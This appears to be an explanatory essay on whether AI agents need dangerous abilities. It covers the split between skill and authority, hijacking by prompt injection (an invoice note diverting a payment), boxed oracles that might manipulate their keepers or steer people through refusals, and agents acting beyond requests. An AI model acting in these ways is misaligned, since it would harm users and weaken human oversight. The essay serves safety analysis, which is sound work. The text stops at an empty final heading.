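# Do useful AI agents need the abilities that make their misuse possible?

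## What would it mean for an agent to need a dangerous ability?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a program that runs code. Claude Code, which writes and runs software, is a well-known example. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes agents as usually consisting of one or more generative AI models and "scaffolding" software that gives the models tools and some discretion over how to use them. A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can act on its own, for example by sending an email or moving money.

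Much of what makes an AI agent useful could also do damage. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a system that writes working code can help write malware, and a system that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack. Some people have gone further and claimed that a safe AI would have to be useless. Such claims are hard to judge as they stand, because "ability" covers two things that an engineer can change separately, and "need" can mean anything from logical necessity to commercial habit.

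### Skill and authority

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent needs the skill to read a bill, match it to an order and fill in a payment form. It also needs authority, in this case a login to the firm's bank account. Skill here means what a model can do if nothing stops it, and authority means what the owner permits the agent to do and connects it to.

An agent's skill and its permission to use that skill can change separately. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, treats skill as a property of the machine and permission as a relation between the machine and its setting, so permission to work alone in a warehouse does not allow a robot to work alone in a care home. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's authority shrinks although the agent itself does not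 change. A firm has tested a trading agent under certain market conditions and lets it place orders by itself. When the market becomes disorderly, the old tests provide little evidence of how the agent will perform, so the firm restricts it to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only.

Reducing an agent's authority can prevent harm that its skills would otherwise allow. A model may write excellent phishing emails, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no means of sending email will not send any, whatever an attacker does to it.

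Firms already face a version of this problem with their staff, since a bookkeeper who can pay suppliers can also embezzle. Shajari observes that employers accept this risk because supervision, professional duty and the prospect of dismissal or a court case restrain people, and that an agent has no career to lose. Access that is acceptable for a bookkeeper may therefore be too much for equally skilled software.

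The word "capability" can mean either a skill or a permission, which makes the two easy to confuse. In machine learning, "capabilities" are the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, which is how Bengio and colleagues define the word. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names one resource and grants a set right over it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the security meaning when it recommends that an agent's capability specify the resource, the permitted operation, the bounds on any values, an expiry date and whether the agent may pass the right on. An agent with many capabilities in the security sense can therefore have broad access but may have little skill. Calling the first meaning a "skill" and the second a "security capability" avoids the confusion.

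### Three routes to harm

The invoice agent can do damage because its user wants it to, which is misuse. For example, an employee tells it to pay an account that the employee secretly owns, and it does.

An agent can also do damage because an outsider redirects it, which is called hijacking. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, in which they write instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a hostile user types the instructions through the ordinary interface, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in a web page, file or email that the agent will open while serving an honest user. Only indirect injection is hijacking in the sense used here. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, current agent designs generally combine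 the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation.

*GreyZone* (2026) includes a test of this sort on a banking assistant. The testers submitted an invoice with a note that tried to divert the payment from the real vendor to someone else. In one run, the assistant retrieved the invoice, selected "Alice" as the payee, chose a payment method, and then asked the user for confirmation, as its system prompt required. If the user had confirmed without checking the name, the firm's money would have gone to the wrong payee.

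Hijacking tends to succeed much more often when the attacker tries harder. When NIST and the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks specifically for an agent running on a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. That model is now old, but a low success rate for existing attacks is still weak evidence that an agent is safe.

In the remaining route, nobody intends harm. The agent misreads a decimal point, pays a bill twice, or does something that nobody asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured a mild form of this. In their test, the user wanted an email assistant only to summarise an inbox, which held an ordinary professional message containing some request, such as to confirm receipt. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, sent a reply anyway in 49.8% of cases.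 A version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection did so in 85.1%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer only a tentative explanation, but the result is a reason not to treat the routes as one problem, since the model trained to resist hijacking took unrequested action more often.

### Why obedience cuts both ways

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that making an agent follow people's instructions more exactly helps prevent unwanted action but also makes the agent easier to misuse. They discuss AGI, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at practically all intellectual work, and call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. An aligned AGI would not do so of its own accord, but it would carry out the plans of whoever controls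 it, and some of those people will have bad plans. A misaligned AGI would be less useful to a would-be dictator, who could not rely on it to follow a plan through several steps.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject Simon Friederich's argument that the tradeoff is a matter of definition because a fully aligned AGI by definition does what its operators want, "whatever that is". They reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. If the group includes everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside it whose interests the system could override. This shows that the definition alone does not settle the matter, but it is less comforting than it looks, because the members of so large a group want incompatible things and someone has to decide whose wishes prevail. They also point out that alignment comes in degrees, so a system could in principle be aligned enough to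 prevent a takeover but not enough to make large-scale misuse easy.

Their case for a tradeoff in practice rests on the techniques that developers use. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also means it gives better answers to a poisoner. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Anyone able to retrain the model can use the same techniques to give it worse aims. They admit that this part of the argument is speculative, and say only that the same tradeoff might exist, less severely, for current systems. The tradeoff is easy to see in the invoice agent, where better obedience means fewer duplicate payments but also means that the dishonest employee's transfer goes through.

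In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that asking whether the human or the machine did wrong makes sense while AIs are tools. Once they are agents, misusing one means telling it to act on its own, and what follows looks much the same as if it had started unprompted. The technical work also overlaps. Monitoring users takes much of the same machinery as monitoring models, and detecting a model that will turn against its developers resembles detecting one with a planted hidden trigger. For policy, Ngo thinks it matters more who is acting. Openly releasing powerful models looks reckless if the fear is terrorists with bioweapons, but it might help the defenders if the fear is states, which will have the models anyway. Ngo suggests thinking instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs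 trying to grab power illegitimately, where it often does not matter which of them is in charge.

The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* criticises a related distinction for a different reason. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but plenty of people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their behaviour well.

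Ngo is persuasive about seizures of power, where the human and the machine may be hard to tell apart and the response is the same. The proposal is less useful for deciding what an invoice agent should be allowed to do. Checking customers' identities may keep a known fraudster from renting the agent, but it won't stop instructions hidden in a bill from misleading it. The agent could also pay a bill twice by mistake, without anyone trying to seize power. When deciding on restrictions, it is still useful to distinguish the three routes, because a given restriction may close one and leave the others open.

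### The thesis, strong and weak

The claim that useful agents need dangerous abilities has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, every useful task has a harmful counterpart that requires no extra skill or authority. If S(t) is the set of skills that a task t requires and A(t) is the authority it requires, the strong form is that for every useful task t there is a harmful task h with S(h) ⊆ S(t) and A(h) ⊆ A(t).

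A single useful task with no harmful counterpart is enough to refute the strong thesis, and some exist. For example, an arrangement that can only pay a fixed rent to one landlord once a month can't be used for theft. But banks have offered standing orders for decades, and nobody needs an agent for one. If all the counterexamples are like this, refuting the strong thesis offers little reassurance.

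In its weak form, the claim is only that some valuable body of work, taken as a whole, requires enough skill and authority to do serious harm, even if many of its individual tasks are harmless. The standing order is therefore not a counterexample. To refute the weak thesis for a firm's accounts department, for example, someone would have to divide the work among narrowly equipped agents, keep them from combining their skills and authority, and still get most of the value.

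Either form can include the word "inherently", which has three readings. First, the link between use and harm might be logical. Sending money to an account that a stranger has named is the same operation whether the stranger is a roofer or a thief, and no advance in engineering will change that. Second, the link might hold only for present methods. Hijacking, for example, works because today's models take instructions and data in one stream, and a different design could end that. Third, the link might hold because of what buyers reward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that AI companies have reason to align their systems with users, who pay more for a more useful product, even where this weakens protection against misuse. A company could sell an agent that challenges its owner's suspicious requests, but few people might buy it. These readings call for different responses. Research may remove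 a link that comes from present methods, and liability law may shift one that comes from the market. Neither can remove a logical link, though they can limit how much authority is at stake.

### Paying the invoices

When the invoice agent has full access to the firm's account, it is a clear example of the strong thesis. Paying a fraudster takes the same skill and access as paying a supplier. Criminals exploited this long before AI agents existed. In an invoice or mandate scam, the victim means to pay a genuine bill, but a criminal, often by breaking into an email account, persuades the victim that the supplier's bank details have changed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts the 2025 losses on business accounts at £28.0 million over 2,092 payments, or about £13,400 each.

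The firm could limit the agent to approved payees and £500 a payment. If each of those 2,092 payments had been capped at £500, the businesses would have lost about £1.05 million, under 4% of what they actually lost. This estimate is rough because people, not agents, made those payments, and a thief who knows the limit can send several small bills. The payee list gives more protection because the agent will refuse to pay any account not on it, whether the request comes from a dishonest employee, a note in an invoice or the agent's own misreading. The agent can still pay an approved supplier twice or pay one that overcharges.

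The restrictions also block legitimate payments. UK Finance notes that businesses regularly make genuine high-value payments, which makes fraudulent ones hard to spot. A £500 limit stops both. The list blocks the first payment to any new supplier, as well as payments to an existing supplier that really has changed banks.

If Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right, rewording the rule won't solve this last difficulty. In their example, someone emails the agent to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if this is true, but the email reads the same either way. The researchers argue informally that any fixed policy will therefore either let some attacks through or refuse some honest requests. The argument applies to an agent that has only the message to go on. A clerk can usually settle the matter in five minutes by calling the supplier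 on a number already on file, and the firm may well decide that new payees are worth that time. If it instead lets the agent add payees based on an email, the list no longer stops fraud, because adding a thief's account takes the same skill and access as adding a real supplier's.

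## Would an AI locked in a box still be useful?

Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel that people watch. This limits an agent's authority about as much as possible, because a boxed AI keeps all its skill but loses every tool except a way to send out answers. Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Most of them imagine a system far more intelligent than any person, with goals that its makers got wrong, that would look for ways out. If a box could hold such a system and still let valuable work through, that work would need great skill but hardly any authority.

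### Scissors and clay

A common complaint about boxing an AI is that a safe box would make the AI useless. In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates this with scissors. Safety scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still hurt someone. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber removes the danger, but also stops them from cutting paper. They might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky thinks this only helps if someone can name something very useful that cutting clay would achieve.

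A box limits what can pass between an AI and everyone else without reducing the AI's skill. It is therefore less like safety scissors, which have blunter blades, than like an office guillotine with a guard that lets paper through and keeps fingers out. The boxed AI's usefulness depends on how strict the limits have to be and what they still let through.

### Down to a single bit

In an imagined dialogue, Alice proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it may pursue something else if its goals turn out wrong, and that "only answering questions" is hard to define formally. He adds that an oracle is no safer than a genie, an AI that carries out requests in the world, if its owners plan to ask it for a genie's code and then run it.

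Alice first puts the AI's computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers. The AI can no longer build or move anything itself, so it is useless for jobs that require either. Bob worries that it could still send signals by varying the currents in its transistors, which give off radio waves. So Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob points out that it can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice then decides not to tell it about humans, which would make it a poor adviser on medicine or law. Bob replies that it may still deduce a lot from its own code.

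Alice then limits the answer to a few bits and fixes when it is sent, since the AI could otherwise pass information through its timing. A few bits can't convey a design or an explanation, but they can indicate a choice between options that people have drawn up. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that an AI with bad goals would name whichever policy suited it, perhaps the one more likely to produce another hostile AI.

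In Alice's last version, the AI may only submit a proof of a theorem that people chose beforehand. The proof must start from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

The policy question and the theorem question both produce one bit, but the AI could freely pick either answer to the policy question and has much less control over the answer to the theorem question. If the theorem has no proof, the checker outputs 0 whatever the AI writes. If it has one, the AI can produce a 1 by submitting it or a 0 by withholding it. As Yudkowsky notes, a 1 is therefore trustworthy even if the AI is untrustworthy. A 0 may mean that no proof exists, that the AI couldn't find one, or that it chose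 not to give one.

When Alice suggests asking the boxed AI whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable, Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the AI could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but says his own field, the theory of safe AI, would gain perhaps a month, because its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work is thinking up theorems. When Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, Bob objects that this would again give it a rich channel through which it could smuggle a harmful idea into the design of future AIs.

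Bob complains that mathematical results don't save the world, but that objection depends on what he counts as useful. He also complains that a proof checker can only help people who already know what to ask it, which applies whatever they hope to gain.

### Oracles that can say more

Other researchers tried to find an oracle that would be safe without being so limited. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine several ways to control an oracle and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. It could use them to flatter, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or to set off events that eventually lead to its release.

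In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would get it released, and release would give it more reward than anything else. An ordinary oracle would then always choose such an output. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove its motive to manipulate, but also any motive to answer well. They propose two designs that keep a motive for good answers.

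In the counterfactual oracle, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system waits to see what really happens and scores the hidden answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. Let F be the quantity that people want to know, such as a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. The reward is

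R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that pays best for an honest estimate. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². If F has mean μ and variance σ² when nobody reads the answer, the expected score in an erasure is −σ² − (μ − o)², which is highest when o = μ. The oracle therefore does best by stating the value it expects F to have in a world where its answer stays hidden. Persuading a reader earns it nothing, because whenever there is a reader the reward is already zero.

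This design doesn't limit the length of the answer, and people can ask it many questions at once. But each question needs an outcome that a machine can measure, even when nobody acts on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The reply is informative only if, in an erasure, somebody still tests the treatment and the scoring system records the result.

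Another limit is that publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose fortunes depended partly on the forecast. A company that would have made 6 if nobody saw a forecast made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. Because the network was predicting a world without its own influence, its error fell to zero for erased forecasts but stayed above zero for published ones. Such predictions are less useful to an investor, but they could help with warnings. If someone asks about a preventable accident, the useful answer describes what will happen if nobody hears the warning.

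The low-bandwidth oracle gets its reward after people have read and used the answer, so it does have a reason to manipulate them. Its safety comes from a fixed list L of permitted answers, none of which could lead to its release. To pick a share for the coming week, for example, L would be the companies on the exchange and the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

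This oracle can handle vaguer questions because a person can score its answers. To learn which research project deserves money, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The oracle works badly for questions where naming an outcome makes it happen. For example, if investors buy whichever share it names, its answer causes the price to rise instead of predicting the rise.

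Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half separately, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message. The £500 limit on the invoice agent had a similar weakness, since a thief could send several small bills. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each part before asking for the next, but this works only for questions that divide into parts someone can check.

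If their assumptions hold, both designs answer questions that people would pay to have answered, so a boxed AI can still be useful in the everyday sense, though Bob wanted much more than that.

### Does useful have to mean saving the world?

Yudkowsky sets such a high standard for usefulness because he expects other people to build AI too. In a long list of dangers, since published in an edited version by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he predicts that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A developer who builds only weak and harmless systems does nothing to stop them. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the world needs a "pivotal" act (a "pivotal use" in MIRI's version) large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers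 use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

Yudkowsky then claims that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a pivotal act that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. The developer's rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as strong as the developer. If a modest tool were enough to stop them, people could already do it without AI. An AI that could stop them must therefore be able to do things that people can't, and he concludes that its safety can't depend on its being weak.

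An AI locked in a box could still have enormous skill and supply ideas for people to carry out. However, people may be unable to tell a good idea from a trap. If they could check the AI's ideas, they might be able to use it without trusting it.

The argument also uses "useful" in an unusual sense. An AI counts as useful only if it prevents every disaster that anyone else's AI might cause, so an AI that only cured malaria would fail the test. The test is this strict because a cure is worth much less if everyone dies a year later. But this means that whether a boxed AI counts as useless depends on how likely such a disaster is. Someone who thinks it unlikely can still value a boxed AI that proves theorems.

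A further assumption is that safety must come from a single act. The forum post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together through many smaller acts. This takes more coordination but may be more feasible and require less extreme risk. On this view, an AI that makes one modest contribution could be worth having. Bob dismisses such contributions as one more thing added to a big pool, and MIRI's list says that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger. Neither reply shows that small contributions can't add up, since a delay gives people time to do more.

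The argument still supports a narrower point, that a developer who keeps an AI in a box gets no protection from a rival who doesn't. This is a good reason not to rely on boxes alone, but it has little bearing on whether a firm or a laboratory could get good work out of a boxed AI.

### Getting a whole design through the gap

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post written in reply to the list, argues that a boxed AI could do something big. It starts with Alice's proof checker and extends the idea to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The certificate is a proof if the question is mathematical, or a program if the question is whether any program of a given length meets a specification.

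People mustn't look at the certificate, though, because many programs may meet the specification, and an untrustworthy AI could choose one with a harmful feature that the specification doesn't mention. So people learn only that a suitable program exists. A commenter on the post objected that this isn't much help, since finding the program may still be extremely hard.

The post's answer uses interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier by answering its questions. In a standard example, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green one, and a friend claims that they differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is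 about one in a million. Because the choice is secret and random, the colour-blind person can confirm a difference they can't see. Computer scientists have proved that interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

People can extract a complete answer because these problems include confirming that something does not exist. They first ask whether there is a certificate shorter than some number of bits, and narrow the range until they know the length of the shortest one. Then they ask whether any certificate of that length begins with 0. The verified answer, whether yes or no, tells them the first bit. They repeat this for each bit, so a 1,000-bit certificate takes about 1,000 more questions. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest certificates. Only one certificate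 fits that description, so the AI can't choose which one they get.

A long answer can therefore be safer than a short one, if the AI has less control over what it says. When Alice's AI chose between two policies, it controlled the single bit that left the box. An AI that answers by interactive proof may release thousands of bits, but it can influence them only by refusing to answer.

The post treats refusal as the most serious flaw, calling it a "potentially fatal obstacle". An AI that can answer ten questions but may stay silent on any of them has 1,024 possible patterns of answers and silences. If people choose each question based on the earlier results, the AI could use those patterns to steer them towards a plan of its own. They could switch to another AI when they suspect that one is holding back, but they would need to know how hard the questions are. They could also fix the whole series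 of questions in advance, but that requires a plan that is already good enough to succeed. No one knows how much extra work the AI would have to do to produce such proofs, either.

According to the post, a box of this kind could clearly design software to a specification, find security flaws and crack codes, but none of this would be pivotal. Designing molecular machines would be pivotal if anyone could describe the wanted machine mathematically, but that may not be possible. The post names the lack of mathematical definitions as the main obstacle, which repeats Bob's point about theorems. The box also restrains only the AI, so an owner who wanted to break into a bank could use it to find security flaws.

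### The useless question gets an answer

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check, rather than as a paper in English. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now, people know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why, which is roughly the position Alice's box would have left them in.

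*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), issued the next day, explains why the communities have full confidence in the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Several checking programs then accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so checking the proof took far less work than finding it.

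Bob never denied that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof has not made the world safer from rival AIs. But it is valuable by any ordinary standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million prize for solving the problem, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Nobody had boxed Claude the way Alice imagined. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and Alice's box forbids that kind of exchange. Dozens of people also compiled the published code on their own computers. Only the final checks resembled her design, because they ran on an inert copy of the proof that any malicious code in the original files could not reach. The proof shows that a result like this can pass through a narrow channel, but it doesn't show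 that an AI restricted to such a channel from the start would have found it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a case with less human guidance. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude had far less to discover. The task and the test of success were also clear before it started.

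### Can the checker be trusted?

All of this depends on the checking program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Kleppmann adds that the checker is itself a small, verified program, so getting a false proof past it is virtually impossible.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that as AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, people found many in Lean's core checker and in other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The remedy was to build checkers that are themselves proved correct. Breitner had just finished one, and it was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. A verified checker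 is much less likely to contain an error than an ordinary program, and several independent checkers would all have to miss the same false step.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Checkable output has also been useful outside pure mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

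Claude could do this because programmers had already written down much of what they wanted the code to do. The libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that an automatic process turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the code would not crash on any input up to a set size, not just on the inputs somebody had tried. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many to review by hand, but a computer can check them.

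Claude wasn't in a box here either. It also wrote repairs for hundreds of the bugs it found. There are usually many ways to repair a bug, and a proof that the repaired program won't crash doesn't show that the repair is otherwise harmless. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes hiding the AI's certificates to deny it this same freedom to choose among solutions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 specific starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of computer. A library could pass and still give wrong answers or leak a password if no specification ruled that out.

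*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification is now the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had an AI model translate a program into formal language by itself, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but say that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and specification it starts from. Their employer sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. When the AI writes both the specification and the proof, someone still has to judge whether the specification is what people wanted, and no proof checker can do that. Bob objected to letting the AI propose its own theorems for much the same reason.

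A narrow channel therefore works well where people can state the result they want beforehand and a machine can check it. Part of the invoice agent's job is like this. The firm can require that every payment go to an approved supplier, match the price on an order and not repeat an earlier payment. An untrusted model could then propose payments, and an ordinary program could release only those that meet these rules. This would catch the duplicate and inflated bills that the list of approved payees let through. Someone would still need to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by phone.

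## Can an AI that only gives advice replace one that acts?

A developer could let an AI read whatever a job requires but remove its means of acting, rather than confine it completely. For example, the AI could recommend a payment and a clerk would make it. The AI keeps its skill but loses most of its authority. How useful this arrangement is depends on how much of the job's value comes from acting.

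Repairing a running service is a good test because it requires both thinking and acting. Suppose an online shop's checkout page starts failing for some customers at two in the morning, an hour after the shop released a new version of its software. Someone has to find the cause, stop the losses, write a fix and install it without breaking anything else.

### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for what he called "tool" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which later became MIRI, for assuming that an advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but only displays them, so a driver who dislikes one can ask for another.

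In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and other options that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can turn either kind of system into the other. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all modern software, but was less sure that it would hold for every future AI. Unlike an oracle in a box, a tool has no goal that someone must hold in check, so it may misread a question but has no reason to trick anyone.

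Karnofsky also answered the objection that an AI needs to act to gather data. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. For example, it could advise the shop's engineer to switch on more detailed logging. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky said that such people would also ignore theories of safe design, so security measures are needed to stop them. That is a fair reply to MIRI, but it doesn't make tools more competitive with agents.

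It is easy to restrict today's language models to giving advice, and just as easy to undo the restriction. If a model writes "restart server 4", an engineer can read it as advice or a program can run it as a command. The model needs the same skill either way. Restricting a model to advice therefore gives little protection against misuse, since a dishonest user can follow the advice or write a short program that does. The restriction helps more against hijacking, because a person may notice that a recommendation makes no sense.

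*Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI asked only for a plan may recommend that it be allowed to act. The best plan makes good use of the available resources, and the AI itself may be the most effective of these. If the shop's engineer asks how to get the checkout working as fast as possible, an honest answer might be to give the AI the engineer's login. The AI could recommend this without any hidden motive. The engineer can refuse, but that may delay the repair.

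### The cost of keeping a person in each step

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against Karnofsky that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because agents don't have to wait for anyone.

The argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can't more than double the speed of its decisions. In the shop, suppose the AI takes 50 minutes to do the analysis and the engineer spends another 10 reading its advice and typing commands. Removing the engineer would save 17% of the time. If a better AI finishes the analysis in 2 minutes, removing the engineer would save 83%. The pressure to remove the engineer therefore grows as the AI improves.

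People can also make the result worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who approve an AI's suggestions all day may also lose the skill to judge them, and then their approval adds delay but not much safety.

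One of Gwern's own examples also shows why a firm might want to keep the delay. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern's explanation is that no firm of this kind could have many people in its loops and stay profitable, so people had trouble working out the problem and stepping in before the losses mounted. Removing people made the business fast enough to compete but also made the error far more expensive.

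Gwern admits that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the push for agents to what users want. So far the market has gone the way Gwern predicted, and programmers now let agents such as Claude Code run commands as well as suggest them. This supports the claim about what people buy, but it doesn't show that they are right to accept the risk, since some of the damage may fall on others.

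### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

Gwern also claims that an agent will be better than a tool even at giving advice, because an AI that can choose its own actions can learn and reason more efficiently.

"Action" here has a very broad meaning that includes choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. Such choices can save a lot of work. For example, researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial would need.

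Most of these choices give an AI no power over anything outside its own computation. Deciding to think longer about a log file doesn't let an AI delete the file. Choosing which logs to search next requires permission to read them, which could expose private data, but not permission to change the shop. Gwern is right that a tool unable to make such choices would be worse, but a developer can allow them and still leave every outside action to a person.

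Advice works less well when the diagnosis takes many experiments on the live service. Suppose the new version arrived just as a sale doubled the usual number of customers, so the logs can't show whether the software or the extra traffic is causing the failures. Putting the old version back on one server would settle the question, because both versions would then face the same traffic. An adviser could suggest this test and wait for the engineer to run it. But if the diagnosis takes thirty such tests, the waiting adds up, and the engineer may skip some.

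Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match a tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Real agents sometimes fail at that, as the email assistant did when it sent replies though its user had asked only for a summary. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but the best agent a firm can buy may be much worse than the best possible one.

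Language models acquire much of their skill by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any experiments, which suggests that an AI can become very capable before it acts. But Gwern observes that after this kind of training, GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents well. A developer who doesn't train a model to act may therefore still get one that has learned to behave like someone with goals.

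### Many limited services

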